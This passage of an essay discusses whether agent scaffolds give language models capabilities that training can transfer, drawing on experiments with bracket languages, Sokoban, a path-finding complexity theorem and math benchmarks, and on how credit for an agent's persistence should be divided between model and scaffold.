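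One of their tasks used Dyck languages, which are strings of correctly nested brackets. The strings had 64 symbols and four types of bracket. Some tests used the same mix of types as the original training, while others reversed which types were common and which were rare. The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The harder tests needed longer solutions than most in training.

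In one scaffold, the model proposed a step and a checker estimated how likely the model was to finish correctly from there. Let $V(s)$ be that estimate before the step and $V(s,a)$ the estimate after it. The scaffold took the step back with probability

$$p_{\text{retract}} = \max\left(\varepsilon,\ 1 - \frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small minimum. If a bracket lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the scaffold would remove it three times out of four. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, kept a list of positions to explore. It always continued from the most promising one and tried the two moves that the model rated highest.

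Students the same size as the original model failed to match its performance in its scaffold. Those trained from scratch did worse than the original did without a scaffold, and those that started as copies of it hardly improved. Gai and colleagues varied the number of records, the length of training, the format and the mix of puzzles, but the gap remained. It narrowed with larger students and closed when they were large enough. On familiar kinds of brackets, students of the original size could match a simpler scaffold, which deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error. On the unfamiliar mix, they came close only when their training included some examples of it, so learning and generalisation matter as well as size.

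Gai and colleagues conclude that a scaffold gives a model representational capacity that training on records can't transfer to a model of the same size. Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Bigger networks succeeded, but they are often easier to train as well as more capable, so the same-size model may have failed because of a learning problem rather than a lack of capacity. The first scaffold also had a checker, so a student model working alone had to reproduce the checker's judgement as well as the method.

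They also prove a theorem about a simpler task, deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The model only has to answer whether a direct link exists between two given points. The scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far and asks the model about links from each. With $N$ points, it needs at most $N^2$ questions.

A student has to decide the same thing from the whole map. However long the input, a language model of the usual design has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another. Writing out a few steps doesn't help enough. If the student writes $c\log_2 n$ symbols for an input of length $n$, choosing each from $k$ possibilities, it can produce only

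$$k^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 k}$$

different texts. That number grows slowly enough for a circuit with a fixed number of layers to check every text at once, so the written steps add no fundamental power. Such circuits can't find routes in every network if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory ($\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$) is true. The student therefore can't either.

The theorem concerns networks of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that a small model can't solve a five-by-five puzzle. It also applies only when the written reasoning is short. In an experiment on arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a model trained to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well alone as in a scaffold that checked each step.

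Gai and colleagues found a similar gap with a real language model. They had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions to each competition mathematics problem and then combine them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, this scaffold solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with roughly 31% for the original model alone. A model of the same size, trained to produce the whole process in one go, levelled off at about 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way beat the scaffold, though it was presumably better at mathematics to begin with. When the process used only a few calls, the smaller trained model recovered most of the benefit.

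### A prosthesis or a tool

One reading of this history is that a scaffold is a prosthesis that training eventually makes unnecessary. The resets, the sprints and the shrinking gains on bug fixes support this reading. The other is that a scaffold is a tool that engineers move to harder jobs as models improve. Anthropic's engineer takes this view, arguing that the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. The ProgramBench results and the Minecraft dragon support the second reading.

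Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. On any fixed set of tasks, a scaffold's benefit has to disappear once a model can solve them all alone, even if the scaffold still helps on harder ones. But that can't explain why OpenCode added so little for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which still failed about two-thirds of the bug fixes. A fairer comparison would remove the same scaffold component from several generations of models, testing each model on tasks that are about equally hard for it.

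The two readings also suit different parts of a scaffold. Training can teach methods, such as working steadily to the end of a job or dividing it up sensibly, if the network is large enough or can write out enough steps. But training that ended months earlier can't supply the fact that the sign-in page was finished on Tuesday, however capable the model is, so something has to store that fact and put it back into the context. This is probably why Anthropic could drop the resets and sprints but still built its service around a permanent log.

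### Whose persistence it is after training

The argument from constant weights doesn't apply when training changes the model. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have different weights, so if one stops early and the other carries on in the same scaffold, the difference comes from the models. By Lewis's definition, Opus 4.5 has an intrinsic disposition to keep working as its context fills, and engineers can reasonably call that much persistence the model's own.

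If the model had learned the habit from records of scaffolded runs, the habit would still be its own, just as some people with brain injuries kept their new routines after giving back a pager. However, it isn't clear that Opus 4.5 absorbed anything from a scaffold. Anthropic reports that the tendency to wrap up early went away but doesn't explain what in training removed it, and its disappearance doesn't show that the model acquired the scaffold's skills.

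This improvement also applies only to work the model can see, so it would still need the progress file to continue work on the chat website in a second session. A longer context window or longer written reasoning would let one session cover more of the job, but the record would be in the text that the software feeds back to the model as it writes. Whether that text counts as the model's own memory depends on whether the loop that feeds it back counts as part of the model.

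If engineers keep moving scaffolds to harder tasks, the model's share of the credit for persistence will keep changing. Opus 4.6 deserves more credit for a job it can finish without an evaluator than for the music program, where the evaluator twice sent it back to unfinished work. The model may deserve the least credit for the most impressive runs, because engineers have the most reason to build a scaffold where the model alone would fail. Anyone who claims that a model no longer needs an aid should therefore say for which task, and the obvious test is to take the aid away and see whether the model continues the work.
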